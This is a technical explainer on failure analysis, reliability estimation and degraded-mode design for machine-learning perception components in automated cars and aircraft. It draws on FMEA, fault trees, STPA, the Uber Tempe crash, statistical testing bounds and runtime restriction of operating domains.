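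### Seven ways for an object detector to fail

Suppose the braking system of an automated car uses the output of an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence value. The severities below are illustrative and assume the worst plausible situation.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Worst effect | Severity | Means of detection |
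|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Too few training images of cyclists at dusk | The car does not brake | Fatal | Radar or lidar (laser ranging) finds an object there |
| False object | A reflection in a shop window | The car brakes for nothing and another hits it from behind | Injury | No other sensor confirms the object |
| Wrong class | Few training images of people pushing bicycles | The car predicts the wrong path | Fatal | The object's speed or size doesn't fit its class |
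| Wrong position | A knock to the camera | The car brakes too late | Fatal | Comparison with lidar |
| Late output | An overloaded processor | The car reacts to an outdated scene | Fatal | A timer or time stamps |
| Flickering output | An object close to the detection threshold | The car keeps starting and cancelling its response | Fatal | A count of changes per second |
| Confident error | Consistent mistakes in the training labels | Later software trusts a wrong output | Fatal | An independent source of information |

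Confident errors overlap with the other rows, since a detector can assign high confidence to a wrong class or position. They need their own row because a common protection, ignoring outputs with low confidence, does not catch them.

Missed objects are hard to detect because there is no output to check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a second model that predicts whether the detector has missed a person. The system has to run two large networks, which takes time that a braking system may not have, though it could save time by checking only every few frames. The warning also doesn't include the number or positions of the missed people, so the car could slow down but could not steer around them.

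Some causes of failure lie outside the network, so retraining cannot remove them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. For example, heat can deform a radar's packaging and change the direction of its beam, which worsens the problem of false targets. In a "silent failure", the sensor's driver software crashes and the sensor stops sending data.

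Machine-learning researchers already classify detection errors, but usually to improve accuracy. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes TIDE, a tool that splits errors into six types and calculates how much each affects the detector's overall score. A safety engineer can start from a list like this, but has to add failures that appear only over time, such as late or flickering detections.

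### When the same failure is harmless

Six of the seven failures in the table can be fatal, so the grades hardly help engineers set priorities. Engineers need to know when a failure is dangerous, which depends on what the system does with the AI component's output.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aircraft system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs at airports and warn the pilots. Conventional software collects the network's outputs for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them. If the network misses the sign in seven or more, the crew gets no warning. The system must detect a sign from 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the pilot's reaction and the braking take up about 66 of those metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds and so little time for a second attempt.

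*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stationary one. The moving car's tracker, which follows objects from image to image, loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Seven misses in 12 images would suppress the aircraft's runway warning but would not make this tracker lose the stationary car. The failure mode to record is therefore seven misses in 12 images for the aircraft and 14 consecutive misses for the car, even if both use the same network.

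The direction of an error matters too. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a car that reads a 60 km/h limit as 120 and speeds. If it read 120 as 60, it would annoy the drivers behind it and might cause a rear-end collision, but an accuracy score would count the two errors equally.

Engineers can also measure the effects by simulation. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, fed false information to the control software of simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They compared 9,661 such runs with 8,695 normal ones. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular errors in position all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear errors in position reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly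 increase those odds.

These results fill in the "effect" column without any knowledge of the cause, because the researchers changed the information after it left the perception software. But the results apply to only one type of intersection, and the order might be different on a motorway.

### Working down from the function

The functional hazard assessment described earlier grades the severity of a function's failure. In Pai's example, the function warns the crew that the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. Both losing the function and getting a wrong result from it are graded "minor", meaning a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew, because the pilots should be watching for the signs themselves. The grade covers only the warning, so if the system also braked automatically, the analysts would have to assess that function separately.

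The analysts then trace each failure to its causes with a *fault tree*. The unwanted event is at the top, and the events that could produce it are below, connected by gates. An OR gate means any one of the events is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must occur.

Pai found that an earlier analysis of this system had wrongly treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can also be missing when all the equipment is working, because the network did not detect the sign. This difference affects how the failure can be detected, since a self-test can find a failed computer but not a working network that misses a sign. Pai's revised tree separates false warnings from missed ones and traces them to hardware, to other equipment in the warning chain, or to the sign detector.

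This approach keeps the analysis focused on consequences, but the analysis can stop at a box labelled "sign detector fails" without showing how the detector might fail.

### Working up from the component

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction:

1. List the parts of a product or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, list the ways it can fail.
3. Identify the causes and effects of each failure.
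4. Rate its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, typically from 1 to 10.
5. Multiply the three ratings and start with the failures that have the highest results.

Multiplying the scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can be misleading. A fatal failure that is very rare and moderately hard to detect might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, while a nuisance scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. Engineers who followed this ranking would fix the nuisance first, so they should also consider severity on its own.

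*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert et al., 2025) applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the process of developing a model rather than to the model itself. It divides this process into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists failures and countermeasures for each. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season, and the suggested countermeasure is to specify the season, place or weather in the data request. In another example, camera and radar recordings are out of sync, which engineers correct with time stamps.

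The method is good at finding causes of this kind, which an analysis of the finished network would miss. Its first version did not link failures to their effects on a vehicle. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a "Step Zero", in which developers define the problem and analyse the hazards of the whole system. It also adds a step for producing the correct answers the model learns from, and new rating criteria, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

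### Prompting with guide words

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, uses a list of prompts instead of a list of failures. A team divides the system into nodes, lists the attributes of each node and combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "other than". The team then discusses whether each resulting deviation is possible and what it would cause.

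For a sign detector, "no detection" is a missed sign and "other than the correct class" is a misreading. The guide words are most useful for finding less obvious failures. "Part of" might suggest a box that encloses only half a sign, so that the software cuts off a digit, and "as well as" might suggest a second, false sign next to the real one.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Seven guide words, five attributes and six nodes already give 210. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this growth. It also notes that success depends heavily on the analysts and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. This is a particular problem with neural networks. For example, combining "more" with "confidence" would reveal confident errors only if someone had listed confidence as an attribute.

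*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with learned components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines HAZOP with fault trees, using guide words to find hazards and then a fault tree to work out which component failures lead to them.

### When nothing has broken

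A component can cause an accident even when its output is correct. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) describe a car that locates lane markings accurately but follows old ones that roadworkers have removed. Another example is a drone that has learned to bank left to avoid collisions, which is often a good manoeuvre. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so the drone turns into the other's path. An FMEA of the network might find no failure in either case, and Smith and colleagues recommend using their categories alongside it.

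*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control instead of failures of parts. A controller, which may be a program or a person, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback. It also has a *process model*, a representation of the current situation that may be wrong.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The crash illustrates the steps in identifying failure modes, although hindsight makes them look easier than they are.

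1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is the death of a road user. The hazard is a car that approaches a person without slowing down enough.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Perception software reports objects to planning software, which controls the brakes. A human operator supervises both and can take over.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if it is absent, incorrect, too early, too late, out of order, too long or too short. In this case, braking was absent.
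4. **Find out why they might occur.** This step leads to the particular combination of causes described below.
5. **Derive safety requirements.** One might be that the car must slow down for any object that could enter its path, whatever its class.

According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. The design did not allow emergency braking only to reduce the force of a crash and relied on the operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show and looked up about one second before impact.

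An FMEA could have found the detector's wrong and flickering classifications, but probably not the braking rule, which worked as designed. The rule was dangerous only when combined with late recognition and an inattentive operator. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

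There is some evidence that STPA finds more than the older methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA on safety-critical software were on average 12 per cent more effective than those who used FMEA and 21 per cent more effective than those who used fault trees. They also took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But these results do not show how well STPA works on a trained network.

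*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards. DeepSTPA, the extension proposed in the paper, found more by also treating steps in the development process and functions inside the network as control actions, but it took longer and was more complex. This comparison comes from the paper that proposed DeepSTPA, not from an independent evaluation, and a longer list of hazards does not necessarily include the ones that will cause accidents.

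### The dispute over FMEA

Khlaaf argues that hardware techniques such as FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. These techniques rely on parts failing at random, at rates engineers can measure, but a model's errors are systematic because they follow from its design and data. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it misses hazards that arise when they interact. Khlaaf recommends methods that cover the whole system, including STPA.

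Schmitt and colleagues avoid the first objection by analysing the development process, in which people can forget to collect night-time images much as they can skip a step in a factory. The analysis therefore does not have to assume that the network wears out.

Pai addresses the objection directly. As noted earlier, the images that a frozen network receives vary randomly, so its wrong answers have a long-run frequency. Pai includes this frequency in the fault tree as a probability of failure, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

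Neither reply fully answers Khlaaf. Pai's probability is valid only if the images in service resemble those used to estimate it. Neither analysing the development process nor putting a probability in a fault tree reveals dangerous interactions. Schmitt and colleagues seem to have conceded this by adding Step Zero.

Still, the objection applies more to the ratings in an FMEA than to its list of failures. Engineers can write down that a network might misread a 6 as an 8, and work out the consequences, without assuming that failures are random. EASA includes an FMEA of the trained item in the assessment it describes for some providers of air navigation services. It is sensible to use FMEA for the component and a method such as STPA for the system around it.

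### Failures between person and machine

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) looks for failures where a person and an AI system exchange information. It describes the person and the AI system each as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and draws both loops in one diagram. For every exchange between the loops, the analysts adapt a general list of failures to the application and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

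The list of failure modes comes from two sets of questions. The first is about the machine's output, for example whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. The second is about the user's intent and distinguishes proper use from misuse, abuse and disuse.

Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented airport where an AI system recommends a new landing sequence after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. One failure is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the system, which is *disuse*. The controller may instead follow recommendations without understanding them, which is *misuse* and a form of *overreliance*. They suggest that both could happen because the data are at the edge of the system's operating conditions or because the recommended sequence changes with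 every small change in the input.

The same technical failure can therefore have two opposite effects, and a measure against one may worsen the other. Training that encourages controllers to trust the system would reduce disuse but increase misuse. Making the recommendations steadier and easier to understand should help with both. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring which recommendations operators accept to detect unusual patterns. The example shows how the method works but does not test whether it helps analysts find more risks.

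In Tempe, the design relied on an operator to watch a car that usually drove itself, and she looked away for long periods throughout the trip. An analysis that lists "operator takes over" as protection should therefore include "operator is not watching" as a failure mode. It should also rate repeated false warnings as more severe than a single one, because they can lead a crew to ignore a real warning.

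### Failing together

A *common cause* is anything that makes two or more components fail together, such as shared training images. If three networks trained on similar images vote on what a sign is, all three may give the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that they are right.

A simple way to test whether two networks fail independently is to count the errors they share. Suppose each misreads 100 of 10,000 test images. If their errors were independent, they would both misread about one of the same images. If they both misread 20, they fail together about 20 times as often as expected. But the count covers only causes of error that occur in the test images, so if no image shows a faded sign, the test can't show how the pair handles faded signs.

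Using different kinds of sensors usually helps more than training another network on the same camera images. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* examines, object by object, where camera and lidar detectors disagree. In each disagreement, one detector could expose the other's error. Both detectors can still fail from a common cause, such as a power failure or an omission in the ODD they were trained for. Misaligned time stamps can also corrupt the combined output even if each sensor works correctly.

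A common cause can also lead one network to make several errors, such as false alarms in successive frames. The runway system tolerates six misses in 12 images, but a smear on the lens could hide the sign in all 12.

The missing warning in Pai's example is graded "minor" because the crew should see the sign themselves. That grade is reasonable if the network misses a sign the crew can easily see, but it is too low if fog or dirt hides the sign from both the camera and the crew.

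## Estimating how often the component fails

Once engineers have a list of failure modes, they need a cautious estimate of each one's probability to compare with the limits in the safety assessment. EASA notes that failure rates for ordinary aircraft parts are often imprecise too, and that applicants should already allow for this under existing guidance.

In EASA's example of the procedure, the applicant starts with a metric for each failure mode, converts it into a probability, adds a margin for the gap between test and operation, and works out how the conventional software that follows the model changes the result. If the taxiway sign reader may miss at most 1 per cent of signs in operation, and the gap could be as large as 0.3 percentage points, it must miss no more than 0.7 per cent in the test.

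### Choosing what to count

The safety assessment requires the share of defective welds that the component classifies as good. Overall accuracy is a poor starting point because it mixes harmless errors with dangerous ones and depends on how common each kind of input is. Only about 2 per cent of the images in the weld-inspection dataset show defective welds, so a program that classified every weld as good would be about 98 per cent accurate while missing every defect.

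Daedalean and FAA's *VLS Project Report*, a 2021 study of a camera-based landing aid by an avionics company and the US aviation authority, sets a separate target for each type of failure. These include the number of false runway detections per flight hour, the probability of overlooking a visible runway for more than a given number of seconds, and the probability that the output remains marked as valid when the guidance error is too large. Most of these targets apply over a period of time, whereas a test set usually gives errors per image.

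### From images to hours

A network that processes ten images a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes an average of 3.6 errors an hour. The least demanding numerical target in aviation is one failure in 1,000 hours. Lohn (2020) calculates in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that, at the same image rate, a component would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet that target if every error counted as a failure.

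Few systems act on a single image, so how the errors are grouped matters as much as how many there are. If the 3.6 errors an hour occur singly, software that waits for several images to give the same result will remove nearly all of them. If they occur in runs of 36, one run occurs every ten hours and lasts 3.6 seconds, during which an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 55 metres.

Pai's "No Entry" sign system gives no warning if its network misses the sign in seven or more of 12 images. Suppose the network misses the sign in 5 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the system fails to warn about once in 2 million encounters. If they share a cause, such as a smear on the lens, so that the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, the system fails to warn once in 20 encounters.

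*CoDANN II*, a joint study of neural networks in aviation by Daedalean and EASA, describes both isolated and correlated errors. Isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might correct, are no more likely just after another error. But where training data are sparse or the task is inherently difficult, an error on one image makes an error on the next more likely.

It is therefore often better to count encounters than images:

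dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability that the component fails in an encounter × probability that nothing else catches the failure

If an aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs an hour, the system misses one in 1,000, and the crew overlooks one in 100 of those, both miss a sign 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The crew's rate has to be estimated for the conditions in which the system fails, such as fog. Encounters at different airports on different days are much closer to independent than successive images are.

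Some functions are needed so rarely that an hourly failure rate makes little sense. For these, the industrial standard IEC 61508 sets limits on failures per use. Lohn lists limits from one failure in ten uses at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The tester wants to know how high λ could be before this result becomes implausible, and usually draws the line at 5 per cent:

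e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* says that with no failures in n independent hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 95 per cent describes the method, which gives too low a bound in at most 5 per cent of cases. Daedalean and EASA warn against the common mistake of reading it as the probability that the true rate lies below the calculated bound.

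| Rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to reach the same bound. If the developer retrains the network to remove the failure, the count restarts from zero.

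In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar conclusion using a different rule. After n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is about 50%. Testing for aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would therefore take about a billion hours, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

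The rule is easier to satisfy when failures are counted per encounter. To show that the system misses fewer than one sign in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which a few aircraft could collect.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The rule of three assumes a test without failures, but a network usually makes some errors in any large test. A *generalisation bound* limits how far its true error rate can be from the measured one. Let Ê be the share of errors in n independent test samples, and E the share over all inputs from the same source. For a fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality states that

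P(|Ê − E| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, gives the number of samples needed:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin ε of 10⁻⁴ and 95 per cent confidence, n is ln(40) / (2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 184 million. Daedalean and FAA estimate that recording a million runway images would take 46 hours of flight, and that labelling them would take a team of 20 professionals about six weeks. At that pace, 184 million images would take about 8,500 flight hours and 21 years of labelling.

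A margin of 10⁻⁴ would still be far too coarse, because at ten images a second it corresponds to 3.6 errors an hour. Hoeffding's inequality is this loose because it has to hold for every error rate, including 50 per cent, where chance has the largest effect. If the network made no errors on the 184 million images, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ errors per image, or 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

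A model is "fixed" if nobody used the test samples to choose it. A developer who compares 1,000 candidate networks on the same test set has to divide δ by 1,000, which raises the requirement to about 530 million samples. The condition also covers changes after training, such as compressing the network to fit the aircraft's computer. Daedalean and EASA suggest measuring the errors of the final version on that computer, so that the bound applies to the network used in flight.

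Other bounds use the training data instead of test samples, by allowing for every network that the algorithm could have chosen. CoDANN II gives a classical one:

gap ≤ √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. For a network with a million weights in ten layers, d is around 140 million, ignoring constant factors. Even guaranteeing a gap below 10 percentage points would take about 100 billion training images. With realistic amounts of data, the formula often gives an upper limit above 100 per cent, which is correct but uninformative. Daedalean and FAA therefore recommend taking the figures from tests and using the other type of bound to check whether a model is too complex for its data.

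Their example assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, which allows a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. Their plots support this assumption for most errors, but the errors deviate from it at the extremes, where the most dangerous ones are.

### When the samples do not fit

Both rules require independent samples, but frames from the same video are not independent. The landing aid works from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, which an aircraft at 80 knots covers in about 76 seconds. At six images a second, each approach yields about 460 images, so a million images would come from about 2,200 approaches. If the correlation between errors within an approach is only 0.1, the million images carry about as much information as 21,000 independent ones.

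The samples must also come from the operating distribution. If they don't, the bound holds for the test conditions but not for operation, and more samples of the same kind don't help. Suppose 1 per cent of the images in service come from conditions missing from the test. The component could get all of these wrong, which would add one percentage point to its error rate, 100 times the margin that the 184 million samples were meant to guarantee.

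Bloomfield and Rushby consider valid statistical testing very demanding even for a target of 10⁻³. Testers have to know how often each condition occurs in operation and select tests at random from that profile. The test equipment has to reproduce the real environment, and the pass/fail check has to be correct. Testers also need evidence that no effect builds up over time and makes later operation differ from the test.

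Ordinary machine-learning tests rarely come close to operating conditions. Lohn points out that the test data are almost always a random part of the same collection as the training data. Even careful developers can end up with figures for an easier problem than the one the component will face. Daedalean and FAA left one runway out of their example because the errors there were noticeably biased, most likely for lack of training data, so their figures describe only the remaining runways. They disclose this and present the calculation as an illustration.

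In Lohn's experiments, performance declined gradually as inputs became less like the training data, sometimes about as slowly as human performance did. A component may therefore still be useful slightly outside its tested conditions, but there is no sudden drop to mark where the test result stops applying.

Even with perfect sampling, the bound limits only the average error. Suppose a network misses 0.1 per cent of runways overall but 5 per cent when the sun is low, and the sun is low in 1 per cent of landings. In those landings, the network is 50 times as likely to miss the runway as it is on average. EASA therefore asks applicants to look for parts of the ODD where errors concentrate, and to exclude those parts or protect the system there by other means.

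### Building around an unreliable component

In 2020, Lohn concluded that AI's poor reliability was a bigger problem than how it was tested. The best image classifiers were wrong more than once in 100 images, even on images like those they had learned from, so better tests would only have confirmed that they were unfit for critical use. The target accuracies in the Alstom paper suggest that the gap between AI's reliability and what critical use requires was still wide in railways in 2026. Since Lohn's paper, researchers have tried to get stronger evidence from tests. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), for example, bases a certification argument for camera-guided landing on a statistical verifier that works with any type of model. Researchers have also looked for ways to make a system more reliable than its AI component.

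Redundancy is one way to reduce the risk of failure. As Lohn notes, carmakers may build a function of the highest integrity level, ASIL D, from two sufficiently independent parts of level B. Suppose two sign readers each miss one sign in 1,000. If they fail independently, they both miss one sign in a million. If a tenth of their misses have a shared cause, they both miss about one in 10,000, and the second reader reduces the risk only tenfold.

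About 3,000 encounters are enough to test each redundant reader separately, but multiplying their failure rates assumes that their errors are independent. Showing a joint failure rate of one in a million directly would take 3 million encounters, as many as for a single reader that good. The hard part of using redundancy is therefore meeting EASA's requirement to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

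In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply redundancy to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. For research purposes, they assume it belongs to level A, the level for catastrophic failures, and develop structured arguments for its safety, which they had previously done only for a level D system. They say the method needs further work before it is robust and practical at different levels of criticality. The US aviation authority sponsored their report but does not treat it as policy.

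Limiting the component's authority is a more certain way to reduce the testing required. Daedalean and the FAA classify undetected wrong landing guidance as "major" if the guidance only advises a pilot, and assign the guidance function to level C. If the aircraft lands itself, they classify the same failure as "catastrophic" and assign the function to level A. By Lohn's approximate conversion, moving from level A to level C relaxes the target failure rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per hour and shortens the failure-free test from 3 billion hours to 300,000. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could complete that test in one year.

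EASA's current limit is also level C, which is roughly where direct testing becomes conceivable. But the lower classification is valid only while pilots keep checking the guidance against what they see outside.

### Evidence from outside the test

Simulation can supply the hours quickly. Ten thousand simulators running at ten times normal speed would complete 300 million hours in about four months. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate in simulation, but the developer still has to show that the component fails equally often in the real world. This is difficult for a camera component because a network may respond to small differences in texture or noise that people do not notice. Daedalean and the FAA left simulated images out of their analysis of data coverage for the landing aid. Simulation seems better suited to finding dangerous conditions, which developers can then test with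 real data, than to proving a very low failure rate.

Field data avoid this problem but arrive slowly, and people bear the risk in the meantime. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, US roads have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To show that automated cars do better, a company would need nearly 300 million miles without a fatal accident. Showing that they are ten times safer would take about 3 billion miles.

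Bloomfield and Rushby propose collecting such evidence in stages, which they call *bootstrapping*. In the first year, only a few systems are in service, so the developer needs confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours of operation. A successful first year supports a larger fleet in the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, and points out that early users face a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the early users but find the risk acceptable if it is tolerable from the start. They also accept that bootstrapping needs a justified belief in the system's safety before anyone uses it.

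*Conservative Bayesian inference* includes this belief in the calculation. If engineers are 95 per cent confident, from examining the design, that a system contains no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. In the worst case, the chance of a failure in those 10n hours is just under 4 per cent. Without any test it would be at most 5 per cent, so nearly all the confidence comes from examining the design. If the engineers were only 50 per cent confident at the start, the worst-case chance of failure after the same test would be about 40 per cent.

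Developers can hardly justify the 95 per cent prior confidence for a neural network, because they cannot trace its behaviour through its weights and their own tests usually show that it makes errors. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the network as little as possible and to surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered *guards* that check its behaviour during operation. Engineers can examine a guard's design closely enough to have strong prior confidence in it, which makes the short tests meaningful again. The approach works less well in a self-driving car, where a guard may itself need a trained network to detect other vehicles.

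## Defining degraded modes and switching between them

The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend help only if the system can do something safe when one of them raises an alarm. The taxiway sign reader can blank its display. Responding safely is harder for a car at motorway speed, because it cannot get off the road without its perception software.

EASA asks applicants for a concept of operations whose scenarios must include degraded modes "where the AI-based system is not performing as expected". These include cases where no part is broken. In fog, for example, the camera, the computer and the network may all work as designed while the sign reader misreads every second sign, and the applicant still has to specify what the crew does.

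### What a degraded mode has to specify

A definition of a degraded mode is testable if it contains the seven entries below, but not if it only promises "reduced performance". The example is a sign reader with fog or dirt in front of its camera, and the figures are illustrative.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry condition | The monitor rejects 15 of the last 20 images, or the camera sends nothing for one second |
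| Remaining capability | The display shows the aircraft's position on the airport map, but no sign readings |
| Permitted conditions | Taxiing at up to 10 knots, at airports with a current map |
| Fallback | The crew stops the aircraft and asks the tower for directions |
| Time limit | 10 minutes |
| What the operator is told | "Sign reading off: camera unreliable. Position from map." |
| Exit condition | The monitor accepts 190 of 200 successive images, and a pilot switches the function back on |

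The system uses the fallback if the degraded mode also fails, for example because the aircraft loses satellite navigation. The entry condition has to be something the system can measure, so "heavy fog" would be useless without a visibility sensor.

The time limit matters because the system has usually lost a layer of protection. Suppose the remaining equipment fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails during ten minutes in the degraded mode is about 1 in 60,000. If the crew leaves the mode on for ten hours, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000.

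Under EASA's objectives for informing the user, the system should diagnose the failure, propose a remedy such as a backup or a manual procedure, and help carry it out once the user agrees. It should also tell users that it keeps logs of failures. EASA wants users to learn what went wrong, why, and how the failure affects the output.

When a monitor calculates a single score from the network's features, a low score shows that an image is unusual, but it is difficult to tell why. The cause could be fog, mud or a new type of sign. A simple check on a measured quantity, such as visibility, gives the crew a much more useful message, which is a reason to keep such checks even if the score catches more errors.

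### Shrinking the domain after a fault

The simplest rule is to stop after any serious fault, but this wastes a lot of capability. For example, a car that has lost its long-range sensor is unfit for a motorway but may still be able to drive safely in a 30 km/h zone.

Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes that the vehicle carry a description of its ODD and change it during the drive to match what the vehicle can still do. Colwell implemented the idea as a proof of concept on the university's research vehicle. In a paper from the same year, Colwell and colleagues call the reduced set of conditions a *restricted operational domain*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) summarises Colwell and colleagues' example of a sensor failure that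 shortens the vehicle's detection range, after which the vehicle may continue within a smaller domain but not in the full ODD.

With this approach, engineers also do not have to write a rule for every combination of faults. Ten parts that can each work or fail have 1,024 combinations. It is easier to state what each condition requires, such as a detection range of 120 metres for a motorway, and have the software check whether the parts that still work can meet that requirement.

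A shorter detection range translates into a lower speed limit, because the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. If the car travels at speed v, takes a time t to recognise an obstacle and apply the brakes, and then slows at a rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a range d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

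Suppose the delay is 1 second and the car brakes at 5 m/s². With a range of 120 metres, the limit is √(25 + 1,200) − 5 = 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. If a fault halves the range to 60 metres, the limit becomes √(25 + 600) − 5 = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The limit drops by only a third because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Range is seldom the only thing that changes, though.

| Situation | Distance available | Delay | Braking | Speed limit |
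|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensor, dry road | 120 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 108 km/h |
| Reduced range | 60 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 72 km/h |
| Reduced range, and the software needs longer to confirm an object | 60 m | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 59 km/h |
| Reduced range, wet road | 60 m | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 58 km/h |
| Reduced range, with an oncoming car that brakes in the same way | 30 m each | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 47 km/h |

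A developer who adjusted only the range would set the limit at 72 km/h on a narrow road where 47 is safe.

The change of speed is also a hazard. When the fault occurs, the car is still doing 108 km/h, with a detection range of 60 metres. If a stationary obstacle appears at that distance, the car travels 30 metres before the brakes act and hits it at about 88 km/h. Slowing gently to 72 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 5 seconds and 125 metres. Slowing at 5 m/s² takes only 2 seconds, but the driver behind may not expect it. A car doing 72 km/h among much faster traffic may also be a danger, in which case the restricted domain has to exclude motorways and the car has to leave at the next exit.

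*Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo's 2025 master's thesis from Delft, uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that keeps the braking distance within sensor range. It reports better safety margins and efficiency than without such predictions. But the controller is one more trained component to assure, whereas engineers can verify the formula above like any other software. A sensible compromise would be to let the controller choose any speed below the formula's limit.

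Speed limits can also come from the hazard analysis. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) analyzed one hazard for a car that parks itself, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They traced the events that lead to the collision and follow from it, arranged them in a fault tree, and attached measurable conditions such as rain, lighting and the car's speed. They then turned the tree into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and added variables for the completeness of the training data and the object detector's uncertainty. During a drive, the car enters the current conditions into the network and gets a confidence value for the detector.

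The method is attractive because the analysis that identifies the dangerous conditions also lowers the car's confidence when they occur. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated it in a simulator with changing weather, but they report no figures for how well the confidence value predicts errors and set no threshold at which the car should change mode.

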